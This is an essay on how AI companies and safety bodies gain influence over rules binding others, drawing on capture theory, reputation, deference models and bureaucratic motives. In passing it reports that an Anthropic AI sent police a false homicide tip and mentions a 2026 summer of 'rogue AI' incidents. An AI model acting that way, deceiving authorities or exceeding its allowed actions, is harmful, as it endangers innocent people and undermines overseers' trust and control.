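# How AI developers and safety bodies gain influence over rules for others after past successes

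## What does it mean to gain a say over rules that bind others?

In October 2026 Anthropic, an AI company with a reputation for safety work, was showing members of the US Congress a draft federal law that would bind the whole industry, including Anthropic's competitors. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) describes a bill under which outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and test companies' models, and a federal judge could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

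Bodies other than governments often help shape rules that other people must follow. Engineers write electrical codes, accountants write accounting standards, and companies lobby over statutes. Many gained this role after doing something well, or after persuading people that they had. The process has been quick in AI. The leading companies began publishing voluntary safety policies in 2023, and by 2026 they and the organisations that test their models were trying to shape state and federal law. The question is whether a good record brings an organisation credit with lawmakers, peers and the public (its *standing*), and whether standing then brings it a say over rules for everyone else.

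### How one organisation's rule binds another

A rule binds others when parties that did not write it must follow it or face a consequence for ignoring it. The consequence may be a fine, a lost customer or only embarrassment, and it matters a lot who can impose it.

Sometimes an organisation influences others only by example. A *frontier developer* (a company that trains the most capable AI models) may publish a *frontier safety policy*, a statement of which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The policy binds only that developer, but if competitors copy it, a company without one starts to look careless to customers, investors and journalists. Nobody can sue over this, so the practice is enforced only weakly, through comparison with competitors.

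A voluntary commitment gives outsiders a promise they can cite. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, report that President Trump has endorsed a basic framework in which AI companies regulate themselves, and potentially each other, outside formal government monitoring. Enforcement depends mostly on the company that made the promise and on public opinion, although in the United States the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. The government can also start to demand what had been voluntary. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, the White House declared that companies must report security incidents and repair the harm, and called this "not optional". VandeHei and Allen see this as a striking assertion of federal authority, only weeks after the president had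 endorsed a voluntary system. However, the declaration is not a statute, and a court might not uphold it.

Contracts and conditions of access bind more tightly. In *Private Rules, Public Goods* (The Regulatory Review, 2014), the political scientist Jessica Green gives the example of Walmart, which had written sustainability standards for more than two hundred products. A supplier that failed to meet them would lose Walmart as a customer. Thousands of suppliers changed how they made things, though no legislature had voted on the standards. Whoever controls something that others need can enforce rules this way. A company that rents out computing power or sells access to a popular AI model can attach similar conditions.

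Technical standards gain legal force when a law cites them. The National Fire Protection Association, a private American non-profit, writes the National Electrical Code. States and cities adopt the code, and their inspectors can then fail a building that violates it. The legislature keeps *formal authority*, the legal right to decide, but the committee that drafts the code holds much of the *real authority*, the effective control over the decision.

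The last form is the statute, which public officials enforce through the courts. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are state statutes on frontier AI. Unlike the other forms, a federal statute can *preempt* state laws, meaning it overrides them on the same matter. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that Anthropic's draft would preempt laws like these three. So a company that shapes a federal statute may be writing rules for its competitors while cancelling state rules that bind the company itself.

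### Delegated and entrepreneurial authority

In *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014), Green sorts private rule-making by where the power comes from. *Delegated authority* is rule-making power that a government gives to another body, often because of that body's expertise. *Entrepreneurial authority* is power that a private body builds for itself by writing rules and getting others to adopt them through pressure, persuasion or material benefits.

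Her examples of both come from climate policy. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme for trading carbon offsets, states appointed private firms to monitor the offset projects, and a United Nations secretariat monitored the firms. The large emitters favoured this arrangement, and the decision came quickly. They could not agree on emissions trading more broadly, and during their long negotiations two non-governmental organisations wrote the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting rules for corporate emissions that became the standard method. By 2014 more than 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 share index were reporting their emissions using private accounting standards.

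Green predicts from cases like these that states will delegate to private bodies when powerful states agree and a strong central institution can screen and supervise those bodies. When states disagree and the institution is weak or missing, she expects private bodies to write rules on their own initiative, which is entrepreneurial authority. In a random sample of 152 multilateral environmental agreements from 1902 to 2002, she found that delegation was persistent but limited, and that states kept careful control over the bodies they enlisted. A second dataset, starting in 1950, showed entrepreneurial authority growing fast, with most of the growth in the two decades before she wrote. In a few cases, rules that private bodies had written without a mandate became the basis of public regulation.

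Because Washington has largely refrained from regulating AI, Green's theory would predict entrepreneurial authority, and the companies' voluntary policies fit that prediction. Google has proposed something closer to delegation. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, describe its plan for an industry-funded, government-supervised body to which developers would certify their own new models. Green's theory may not carry over to AI, though, because she studied environmental rules that crossed many borders, and a fight inside one country over one technology may go differently.

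Reviewing *Who Governs the Globe?*, which lists expertise, principle and capacity among the sources of authority, Pinto (2013) suggested that these are really sources of influence, with much less reach than the authority of states. He seems right about advice and drafts. Anthropic's bill gave the company no authority over anyone, because only Congress could enact it. His objection is weaker where a private body can itself penalise those who don't comply, as Walmart could. It therefore seems best to speak of authority when an organisation makes the rule and of influence when it affects the content of someone else's rule.

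### When influence amounts to capture

Critics of corporate influence often use the term *regulatory capture*. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* traces the theory to a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, who described the power of the state as a potential resource or threat to every industry. If he was right, every industry has a motive to seek control of that power.

Later writers vary in how broadly they define capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines it as the process "through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". By this definition, a manufacturer that talks a regulator out of an obvious mistake has captured that regulator. The definition may be useful for studying lobbying in general, but it does not distinguish influence that harms the public from influence that helps.

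Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for more. In their definition an industry captures regulation when its own intent and action turn the rules, "consistently or repeatedly", away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Anyone alleging capture therefore has three things to establish:

1. an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute;
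2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Neither influence alone nor an industry's benefit from a rule fully satisfies any of these. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms stopped asking for changes to a US workplace standard on cotton dust once they complied with it. He inferred that they valued the standard because its costs kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss answer that inertia, the many veto points in American lawmaking, or public support could also have kept the standard in place.

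Evidence of intent can mislead as well. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one potentially interested observer predicted. Similarly, a leaked draft bill is good evidence of what a company was prepared to ask for, but it doesn't show whether the company got it.

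Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation. They call it strong when the public would be better off if the rules were scrapped or entirely replaced. They concede that their test may miss real cases of capture, but they think finding capture where there is none is currently the more common error.

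Their first requirement is the hard one to meet in AI. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring the public interest from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works well enough for judging whether an agency has drifted from its mandate, but it doesn't help much when the companies are trying to shape the statute, because the standard itself is then in dispute.

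It helps to ask separately whether an organisation sought influence, whether somebody gave it that influence, and whether the public lost as a result, because the answers can differ. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length an account of the draft bill by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino wrote that the company had advocated the ideas for months and that federal policymakers "wanted to know what this could look like in bill form". If that is accurate, Anthropic sought the influence and officials also invited it. His account doesn't establish whether the public would have gained.

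### Who the actors are

Frontier developers have the most at stake, because the rules they help to write would apply to them. Pielemeier and colleagues compare the five that have said the most about regulation: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies know things about their own models that nobody else does, and they have a lot of money.

Governments have set up institutes to study and test the models. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Britain has the AI Security Institute. OpenAI would like CAISI to become the US government's central testing body. *Third-party evaluators* outside government, such as the non-profit METR, also test developers' models or audit their safety practices. An evaluator needs access that only the developer can grant, and a law requiring evaluations would create demand for its services, so it too has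 an interest in what the law contains.

Funders and campaigners make up the rest. Philanthropic foundations pay for much of the research on AI risk, and advocacy groups such as Encode press lawmakers directly. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said Anthropic's draft bill made him "viscerally angry" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). These groups have no models to sell, but they have convictions, donors and reputations to protect. The term *safety body* covers the government institutes, the independent evaluators and those non-profits whose main work is reducing risks from AI.

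### The claim and its rivals

The claim to test is that success gives an organisation standing, and that standing then gives it influence over rules that bind others. Green gives a reason to take the second step seriously in her chapter *A Theory of Private Authority*, where she calls expertise a key source of legitimacy, and hence of people's consent to rules written by a private body. Anthropic has also planned around the claim, according to Hashim, who writes that for years a big part of the company's stated strategy has been that leading on AI earns it a place in policy discussions in Washington, where it can argue for adequate rules.

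"Success", however, can mean three different things here. One is leading on AI, which means building powerful models and selling them. Another is a reputation for safety, as when Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, describes Anthropic as "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab". The third is a record of pushing for tough rules, which Stanciuc writes is how Anthropic built its name. A company could have any one of these without the others. If lawmakers listen to Anthropic because it is large and technically advanced, its safety work may have had little to do with its influence.

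The first rival explanation is that influence comes from size and money rather than past success. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that frontier AI firms could wield large amounts of power over the political and regulatory system, and a rich firm can hire lobbyists whatever its record. One could test this explanation by comparing organisations of similar size but different records, or by looking at small bodies with good records and little money. If such bodies regularly get the rules they want, money cannot be the only source of influence.

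An organisation may also gain influence because of a crisis rather than its record. After an accident, lawmakers want draft rules quickly and may take them from whoever has them ready. Hashim points to a summer of incidents with rogue AI systems that changed the politics of AI in 2026. If a good record matters, organisations that have one should have been gaining influence before the crisis, and should gain more from it than equally well-prepared organisations with poor records.

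A third possibility, the closest to Green's own theory, is that an organisation gains influence because somebody has to write the rules and nobody else is doing it. On this view its record is incidental, and its influence should shrink once a government builds up expertise. The cases to study are those where several bodies offered to fill the same gap, because if standing explains influence, the one with the better record should win.

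The last rival explanation is that the rules may have been coming anyway, and the organisation merely asked for what it was going to get. Cimino said the risk thresholds in Anthropic's draft came directly from existing California law, so it would be odd to credit Anthropic if Congress enacted them. Evidence of influence would be a request that appears in the final rule but was absent from the lawmakers' earlier drafts and from laws already in force elsewhere.

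These explanations can all be partly true of the same case. Selection bias is also a problem, because successful organisations that went on to write rules are easier to remember than successful ones that nobody consulted. A fair test has to count the second group, along with bodies that gained a say despite a mediocre record. The most useful case would be an organisation that lost its good reputation but kept its size and money. If it still influenced the rules, its influence probably never came from its reputation.

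## Why do lawmakers defer to organisations with a record of success?

A member of Congress who has to vote on an AI bill cannot test a model herself, and her staff may have a few days to read a proposal that a company's lawyers spent months writing. She can, however, ask which organisations have been right before. Philosophers call such a record *second-order evidence*, meaning evidence about whom to believe rather than about the matter itself. Jarczewski (2025), in *Wiser Together*, argues that reputation is an important source of this evidence when people decide whose word to take. The quality of that evidence depends on what the organisation knows and what it wants.

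### Advice from someone who knows more

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model a boss and a subordinate who must choose one of several projects or none. The projects look alike at first, and at least one is so bad that neither person would want to choose without knowing more. Each puts effort into investigating, and either learns what every project would bring or learns nothing. If the boss learns this, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate does, he recommends his own favourite, and she approves it for fear of picking something worse. He then has real authority, although she keeps the formal right to overrule him.

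Suppose the boss is a congressional committee with a 20% chance of working out the facts, and the subordinate is a company with an 80% chance. The committee follows its own judgement in 20% of cases. The company's proposal goes through when the company is informed and the committee isn't, which is 80% of 80%, or 64% of cases. In the other 16%, neither knows enough and nothing happens. The company effectively makes nearly two thirds of the decisions without any legal power.

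How much the boss loses by this depends on how closely her interests match her adviser's. Let *B* be her gain from her favourite project, and let α be the share of *B* that she can expect from his favourite. If she becomes informed with probability *E* and he does with probability *e*, her expected payoff is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*, minus the burden of her own investigation. She keeps investigating until the burden of a little more effort would outweigh its benefit, which is proportional to (1 − α*e*)*B*. So she investigates less when she trusts his motives more (a higher α) or expects him to be better informed (a higher *e*). An adviser with a good reputation therefore faces less checking, and a bad proposal from such an adviser is more likely to get through.

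Overload and urgency have a similar effect. A boss with many subordinates has less time for each. When a decision can't wait, she investigates only briefly, and if her interests and the subordinate's are close enough, she approves the proposal without investigating. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without modelling it formally, that a subordinate might gain by submitting a self-serving project late, though the delay could also make the boss suspicious. Legislatures are often overloaded, and the incidents with rogue AI systems in the summer of 2026 made AI regulation more urgent.

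The model fits Congress imperfectly. In its basic version, the subordinate's preferred option never leaves the boss worse off than doing nothing, but a bad law can be much worse than no law. The boss also represents the lawmaker, not the public. A lawmaker and a company may both want, for example, a quick bill that they can announce, and the public may be worse off as a result. Deferring can therefore be sensible for the lawmaker even when it leads to a rule that harms everyone else.

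### How a record earns deference

Aghion and Tirole discuss the boss's reputation for interfering only when it matters, but their model leaves out the subordinate's past record. A small example can add it.

Suppose a lawmaker gains 10 from following right advice, loses 40 from following wrong advice, and gets 0 from doing nothing. If the adviser is right with probability *p*, following the advice is worth 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 80%. She thinks the adviser is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 50% of the time. Before seeing any record, she therefore expects it to be right 70% of the time, which is below 80%, so she ignores its advice.

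Each success makes it more likely that the adviser is reliable, because reliable advisers succeed more often. After one success, the odds that the adviser is reliable are 90 to 50, a probability of 64.3%.

| What the lawmaker has seen | Chance that the adviser is reliable | Expected accuracy | Average result of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 70% | −5.0 |
| One success | 64.3% | 75.7% | −2.1 |
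| Two successes | 76.4% | 80.6% | +0.3 |
| Two successes, then a failure | 39.3% | 65.7% | −7.1 |

The lawmaker only just starts to defer after the adviser's second success. One failure then leaves the adviser worse off than when it had no record, and it needs three more successes before she defers again. *Power to the People or to the Professionals* (Melnick, 2011) reports a similar observation about real agencies from Carpenter's work on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Successful administrators realise that a reputation takes a long time to build and a short time to tarnish.

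A lawmaker needs less confidence in an adviser when doing nothing would be harmful. Suppose a crisis makes the payoff from doing nothing −10 instead of 0. The adviser then needs to be right only 60% of the time for the lawmaker to follow the advice, and she will follow even an adviser with no record.

### When a record proves little

This reasoning assumes that the past successes tested the skill the adviser now needs. If the adviser succeeded by building AI models, and skill at building models has no bearing on judging which rule serves the public, then a good judge of rules and a poor one would have been equally likely to achieve the same record. The lawmaker's estimate should therefore stay at 70%, however many successes the adviser has had.

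More plausibly, skill at building models and skill at judging rules overlap a little. Suppose there is some chance that the two go together, and that otherwise they are unrelated. Then even an endless run of successes at building models can raise the adviser's expected accuracy at judging rules above 70% by at most 20 percentage points multiplied by that chance. If the chance is one half or less, the record alone cannot raise expected accuracy above 80%.

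Some knowledge from past successes surely carries over to rulemaking. A company that trains frontier models knows which tests are practical, what safeguards cost and how they tend to fail, so lawmakers have good reason to listen to it on those points. But its engineers have no special insight into how much risk the public should accept, or who should pay when something goes wrong. A record of pushing for tough rules looks more relevant, though hardly anyone can judge it because nobody observes what a rejected rule would have done.

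Oxford Law Blogs (2018) describes research on firms that separates a reputation for results, such as high profits or good products, from a reputation for a pattern of behaviour, such as putting research spending first. A company known for excellent models has the first kind, but the second kind, such as being known for publishing its own failures, seems the better guide to whether a company's advice is candid.

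If an adviser's interests conflict with the public's, lawmakers can't infer from its past success that they should follow its advice, even if it has the right skill. Suppose an adviser always knows which rule is best for the public but always recommends the rule it prefers, and the two coincide 70% of the time. Following its advice is worth −5 on average, the same as following the untested adviser in the table, and further proof of its expertise would not raise that value.

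A long and honest record may come entirely from questions on which the adviser had no reason to mislead anyone. An AI company loses little by advising well on how to run a safety test, since a sloppy test could embarrass it too. But it has a reason to mislead lawmakers about whether federal law should override stricter state laws, because an override would save it money. A calculating adviser might even give good advice on small matters so that lawmakers believe it on a large one. Aghion and Tirole also find that when a subordinate's interests are far from his boss's, he withholds information she could use to overrule him.

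### Carpenter's theory of reputation

A lawmaker may defer to a respected organisation not only because she expects its advice to be right, but also, even when she disagrees, because opposing it would harm her too much. The political scientist Carpenter (2007), in *Reputation and Power*, develops this second idea from the history of the FDA, which decides whether companies may sell a medicine in the United States. He argues that the agency's power comes largely from a reputation that inspires both praise and fear.

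In Carpenter and Krause (2012), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, an organisation's reputation is a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, held among many audiences. For the FDA the audiences include Congress, the courts, drug companies, doctors, patients and the press. Carpenter divides reputation into four parts, which Henry Miller, a former FDA official, lists in *Drug Kingpin* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010):

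- performance, or whether the agency got its decisions right;
- technical skill, or whether it has the knowledge and methods to get them right;
- procedure, or whether it follows the steps that law and science prescribe;
- morals, or whether it shows compassion and resists improper influence.

These parts fit the two conditions for sensible deference fairly well. Performance and technical skill are evidence that an adviser knows something. Moral reputation is evidence about its interests, and procedure gives a little evidence about both. An organisation can be strong on one part and weak on another. For example, people may admire a company's engineering but distrust its motives.

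Politicians sometimes defer to an agency even when they oppose its goals. *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power* (Bertelli and Busuioc, 2020) takes two conditions for this from Carpenter's earlier work, either of which may be enough. The first is that overruling the agency would lose politicians benefits that the public has come to recognise. The second is that the agency has built a coalition that makes resistance politically damaging. The US Post Office had such a coalition, drawn from both parties, in the early twentieth century. It could launch and lobby for programmes that elected officials had not imagined and did not at first welcome.

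Carpenter distinguishes three powers that a good reputation supports. *Directive power* lets an organisation order others to do or stop doing something, such as recalling a drug. *Gatekeeping power* lets it keep a product off the market until the product passes review. *Conceptual power* lets it shape the terms in which everyone thinks about a subject. For example, FDA scientists, with little guidance from Congress, settled what counted as a "well-controlled" study of a drug, and, as Melnick recounts, universities and drug companies came to take their scheme of trials for granted. An AI company cannot give its competitors orders or keep their models off the market, but it can have conceptual power if lawmakers borrow its definitions.

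The theory concerns public agencies, and *The promise of bureaucratic reputation approaches for the EU regulatory state* (Busuioc and Rimkutė, 2019) extends it to more of them. Companies can earn standing in a similar way. According to Melnick, FDA officials came to trust drug firms that embraced the agency's approach to research, including Merck, and approved those firms' drugs relatively quickly. To earn that trust, Merck had to drop many weak products early, which made its record more informative than a promise would have been. But the record could still mislead officials. In an interview with Carpenter, Pharmaceutical Executive raised a point from his book, that Merck's reputation for scientific integrity may have swayed officials to approve its painkiller Vioxx despite early signs of danger.

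### What the critics dispute

Miller doubts that the wish for esteem explains much of officials' conduct. In his experience, they wanted more responsibilities and bigger budgets, and they tried to avoid blame. An official may lose his career for approving a harmful drug but is seldom criticised for delaying a useful one. Carpenter can accept much of this, because fear of blame is also a concern for reputation, and he describes agencies' caution in roughly those terms. But a theory that can explain so many kinds of conduct is hard to refute.

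Another of Miller's objections seems more damaging. Carpenter holds that by 2010 the FDA's reputation and power had both declined appreciably. Miller agrees about the reputation but thinks the power had grown, because Congress had let the agency dictate the wording of drug labels and require further trials as a condition of approval. If he is right, reputation and power moved in opposite directions for years. The fact that laws stay in force long after the reputation that led to them has faded doesn't really answer this objection, because these powers were new.

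Melnick admires the book but calls its reputational theory "somewhat underdeveloped". He finds it hard to see how the theory explains the FDA's decline, since Carpenter says little about how the agency's audiences were changing. A former FDA employee writes in Asterisk that the agency helped bring safe and effective COVID vaccines to the public in record time, yet then suffered one of the sharpest falls in its reputation. The writer blames political polarisation and a wider loss of trust in institutions. Whatever the cause, the agency got less credit than its record deserved, so success improves an agency's standing less reliably than the worked example suggests. Kathleen Boozang, reviewing the book for Jotwell in 2012, doubted that any American agency could win such power again.

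Bertelli and Busuioc accept that reputation brings power, but worry about the effect on democracy. Politicians attach fewer conditions when they give a task to an admired agency, and they check it less afterwards, because its supporters would resist. Audiences also struggle to tell whether an agency has real expertise or has only persuaded them that it does. Carpenter thinks a powerful agency in a democracy plausibly ought to have a reputation for trust and expertise. That is a fair defence of a reputation the agency has earned, but if politicians have stopped checking the agency, they may not find out whether its reputation is deserved.

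### Evidence from the courts

Few researchers have measured whether reputation changes official decisions. *Ruling by Repute* (Guo, 2019) tries to do so using 258 US court cases against the FDA and 402 against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) between 1972 and 2014. Guo scored the tone of each opinion towards the agency from 1 to 3. The FDA won 74% of its cases and the EPA 55%. Even in the cases the agencies won, judges wrote more warmly about the FDA, with an average score of 2.36 against 2.15 for the EPA.

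A judge who rules for an agency tends to write more kindly about it, so Guo also checked whether the tone of earlier opinions predicted later rulings. In cases decided after 1984, a reputation one point higher (half of her scale) over the previous eight years went with a win rate 56 percentage points higher. The average gap between the two agencies was about a quarter of a point, which would correspond to about 15 percentage points. Reputation over the previous four years alone was a weaker predictor.

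The result is suggestive at best. It rests on 24 data points from two agencies, and Guo herself urges caution. In the same regression, a higher past win rate went with a *lower* later one, which suggests there is too little data to separate the effect of an agency's reputation from that of its past wins. An agency that got better at its legal work would also earn more praise and win more cases, even if judges did not defer to its reputation.

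Guo cites a 2007 finding by MacDonald and Franko that Congress was less likely to limit the discretion of agencies with high grades in the Federal Performance Project, which rated agencies' performance. This fits the claim that a good record earns latitude. However, agencies already have a legal mandate, so leaving them discretion is different from enacting a company's draft.

### Networks of experts and accumulated credit

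Lawmakers sometimes trust a whole field of experts more than any one organisation. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, Peter Haas (1992) studied networks of professionals who may work in different institutions and countries but share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Haas argued that uncertain governments turn to these networks, and that the experts then help define both the problem and the options. Their influence lasts longer when some of them take posts inside government.

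Haas also distinguished epistemic communities from interest groups by how they respond to evidence. If new evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, the members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. This standard is hard to meet for people whose employer has money at stake. Agreement within a network can also seem like stronger evidence than it is. Five experts who learned the same theory from the same teachers are not independent sources, and a lawmaker who treats them as independent will become confident too soon.

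Recognition also tends to bring more recognition. Robert Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), which draws on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, describes how a famous scientist gets most of the credit when they write a paper with an unknown one, or when the two make the same discovery separately. Merton thought this was unfair to the unknown scientist but partly useful to science, because a famous name draws readers to important work.

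Lawmakers could make the same mistake about organisations. Suppose an AI developer has one real success, and lawmakers also credit it with a safety test that a little-known evaluator designed. In the worked example, a lawmaker who counts both successes estimates the developer's accuracy at 80.6% and defers to it. The evidence supports only 75.7%, which is too low for her to defer. Her estimate for the evaluator stays at 70% because she credited its success to the developer.

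## Why would a successful organisation want to set rules for others?

Trust from lawmakers gives an organisation a chance to shape rules, but the organisation may not want it. Drafting rules takes staff away from other work, makes enemies, and exposes the organisation to blame if the rules fail. Some organisations turn such roles down. In a review of *Bureaucracy* (1989) by the political scientist James Q. Wilson, davekasten recounts that the US Department of Agriculture tried to give away responsibility for food stamps, which made up two thirds of its budget. Other organisations push for as large a role as they can get. Researchers have proposed several motives for this. Each motive leads to somewhat different requests, so an organisation's requests are some evidence of its motive.

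### Budgets and autonomy in public agencies

In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), the economist William Niskanen gave the best-known argument that public agencies want to grow. He assumed that the head of a government bureau tries to get the largest possible budget, whereas economists at the time usually assumed that officials selflessly corrected market failures (The Monkey Cage, *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*, 2013). He thought that salary, reputation, power and the ease of making changes all rise with the budget, so his assumption should roughly fit even an official who cares mostly about the public interest.

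In Niskanen's model, a bureau offers the legislature a whole year's output for a single budget, which the legislature can accept or reject. A shop, by contrast, sells items one at a time, so customers can stop buying when another item isn't worth its price. In his numerical example, the first unit of output is worth about 200 to the public and each further unit is worth 1 less. Competing firms would produce 100 units, but the bureau produces about 167, and the last of these costs about 158 to produce and is worth only 33. The losses on such units come out of the benefit that the public would otherwise have had from the earlier ones. The legislature still has no reason to refuse the whole package if it compares it only with getting nothing.

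Niskanen expected bureaus to promote demand for their services and discourage competing bureaus. On his account, a government institute that tests AI models would want a law making its tests compulsory and would oppose creating a second institute.

Niskanen developed the model in a 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. The political scientists Miller and Moe called the book the most influential work in support of the view that bureaucracy is a root cause of overextended government. The evidence has not supported the model well. Niskanen admitted that his claims were hard to test, especially for a bureau that is the only producer of its service, such as the Department of Defense. He later narrowed the assumption, proposing that officials maximise only what is left of the budget after the minimum cost of the work. Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and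 Pathologies of International Organizations*, call the original hypothesis "rather battered" and point out that many NATO officials opposed the alliance's expansion.

Wilson thought that the heads of agencies want autonomy more than large budgets, new powers or more employees. His 1978 study of the FBI, quoted in The New York Sun's *James Q. Wilson Offers Warning On Mueller & Co*, calls autonomy "the dominant motive of public executives". An agency has autonomy, in his sense, to the extent that it can act independently of the groups with authority to constrain it. As in Carpenter's theory, it gains this independence by building so much goodwill and prestige that attacking it would harm the attacker.

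An agency that depends on its prestige has reason to avoid tasks that might damage that prestige. Wilson's 1989 book, as summarised by davekasten, gives several examples. The FBI didn't want money for narcotics investigations, because it could not solve drug trafficking as it could a kidnapping. The armed services accepted lower budgets in exchange for less Pentagon oversight. Staff at the Social Security Administration had cheered when their offices extended their hours to serve pensioners, but they hated having to judge who was disabled enough to qualify for benefits. The agency missed deadlines, and morale collapsed.

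These refusals are hard to reconcile with budget maximisation, but the examples were chosen to make a point, so they don't show how common refusal is. Wilson's theory also rules out very little. In The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012), his former student John DiIulio quotes him as writing that officials' choices reflect workload, their colleagues' expectations, and their own convictions. That seems true, but an agency might still seek more power, even if only to protect its autonomy from other agencies.

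Niskanen and Wilson disagree most clearly about whether an agency would accept a task that brings money but endangers its reputation. If Congress offered a government testing institute the power to license AI models, Niskanen would expect the institute to accept. Wilson would expect its leaders to hesitate, because the public would blame them for every dangerous model they approved. If Wilson is right, a good record can make an agency less willing to set rules, since it has more to lose.

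### Professions and the right to treat a problem

Members of a profession also have reason to want rules because rules can keep other people out of their work. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that professions compete over *jurisdiction*, the accepted right to handle a certain kind of problem. A profession claims this right by showing that it can diagnose the problem, reason about it and treat it. Abstract theory helps a profession redescribe a problem as one that belongs to its own field. Clergy, for example, once dealt with much of the everyday unhappiness that neurologists and psychiatrists later described as nervous or mental illness. Once people accepted that description, treating this unhappiness became a doctor's job.

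Abbott described professions as claiming the right to handle certain problems, and pressing those claims at work, before the public and in law. A legal claim usually takes longest to win but gives the most protection, since it can make it a crime for outsiders to do the work. In his account, when one profession takes over a problem, another usually loses it, and when one abandons a problem, others take it up.

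No profession yet controls the work of judging whether an AI model is safe. Software engineers, security specialists, auditors and lawyers could each describe the problem in terms that make them the right people to solve it. Abbott's theory suggests that they will ask lawmakers to require accredited evaluators, and that each group will favour accreditation based on its own methods. Past successes would help their case by giving them examples of problems they had found.

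However, a profession may ask for licensing to protect the public. Patients who cannot tell a good surgeon from a bad one benefit when the law excludes the untrained, and buyers of AI audits might too. To find out whether licensing protects the public or the profession, one would have to check whether people with the required qualifications do better work. Abbott's theory also tends to treat a profession as a single competitor, although its members often disagree about whether they want a licensing law.

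### Missions that expand

People who work for an organisation because they believe in its aims may seek wider powers without wanting money or status. Barnett and Finnemore describe the staff of international organisations as the "missionaries" of our time, who often see spreading good rules as part of their job. They also explain how one task leads to another. An organisation that wants to establish a lasting democracy in a country might begin by training the police. A professional police force needs courts that can try the people it arrests. The courts need trained lawyers and the lawyers need a code of law, so a training course can grow into a plan to remake the country's legal system.

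Staff can also widen their authority by redefining the problem. When "security" meant safety from invading armies, it was mostly the business of defence ministries. United Nations officials helped broaden the term to include human rights and the environment, which gave them grounds to intervene in matters that governments had regarded as domestic. Others accept such moves partly because the organisation seems neutral and expert. Barnett and Finnemore use this appearance to explain why the World Bank has had far more power over development policy than its share of aid money alone would give it.

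The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. Babb and Buira (2004), in *Mission Creep, Mission Push and Discretion in Sociological Perspective*, trace its growth through the letters in which these governments set out their promises. The IMF's founding agreement of 1944 did not provide for conditions on loans. Peru's first agreement, in 1954, was two pages long and contained no explicit performance targets. Its 1963 agreement was six pages long and included targets for public finances and the money supply. Its 1993 agreement was thirteen pages long and also covered trade, privatisation and labour law. Across all borrowers, the average number of binding conditions on structural reform (changes to economic institutions) rose from 2 per programme in 1987 to 16 in 1997. Indonesia's programme included 140 structural commitments at its peak during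 the Asian financial crisis.

Much of this growth followed failure. In the early 1970s the system of fixed exchange rates that the IMF supervised collapsed, and many developing countries started borrowing from private banks instead. The IMF became so short of borrowers that it softened some of its terms. But it found new work managing relations between governments and their private creditors, above all after the debt crisis of 1982. In a sample of letters from six Latin American and Caribbean countries, the share that required governments to keep up with foreign payments rose from under 20% in 1972–81 to nearly 80% in 1982–96. After the Asian crisis of 1997, people inside the IMF concluded that markets could not work efficiently without strong bankruptcy laws and independent bank supervision, and the IMF extended its conditions to those areas.

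Belief in a mission can explain why an organisation grows after failing. When a programme fails, staff who are committed to its aim may conclude that it left out something essential that they should also control. Babb and Buira mention a less flattering explanation that many sociologists have given, that organisations founded to serve the public come to care most about their own survival. Either way, an organisation may want wider powers as much after a failure as after a success. Its record then mainly affects whether others agree, and the IMF could get agreement despite a poor record because its borrowers needed the money.

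The main objection is that powerful governments, not the staff, drive the expansion. Babb and Buira themselves conclude that the structural conditions mostly responded to demands from the US Treasury, which they call "mission push". Some IMF veterans resisted the expansion. Joseph Gold, who had long directed the IMF's legal department, denied that its purposes gave it jurisdiction over economic growth. Jacques Polak, who had developed its original approach to lending, opposed making the free movement of capital part of its mission. Barnett and Finnemore accept that strong states sometimes drive these organisations, but reply that theories which treat organisations as tools of states leave no room to test for anything else. This is a fair criticism of the theories, but it doesn't show who was in charge at the IMF. Their later book, *Rules for the World* (2004), doesn't settle the matter either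 because, as one reviewer observed, its case studies describe how organisations changed rather than test hypotheses.

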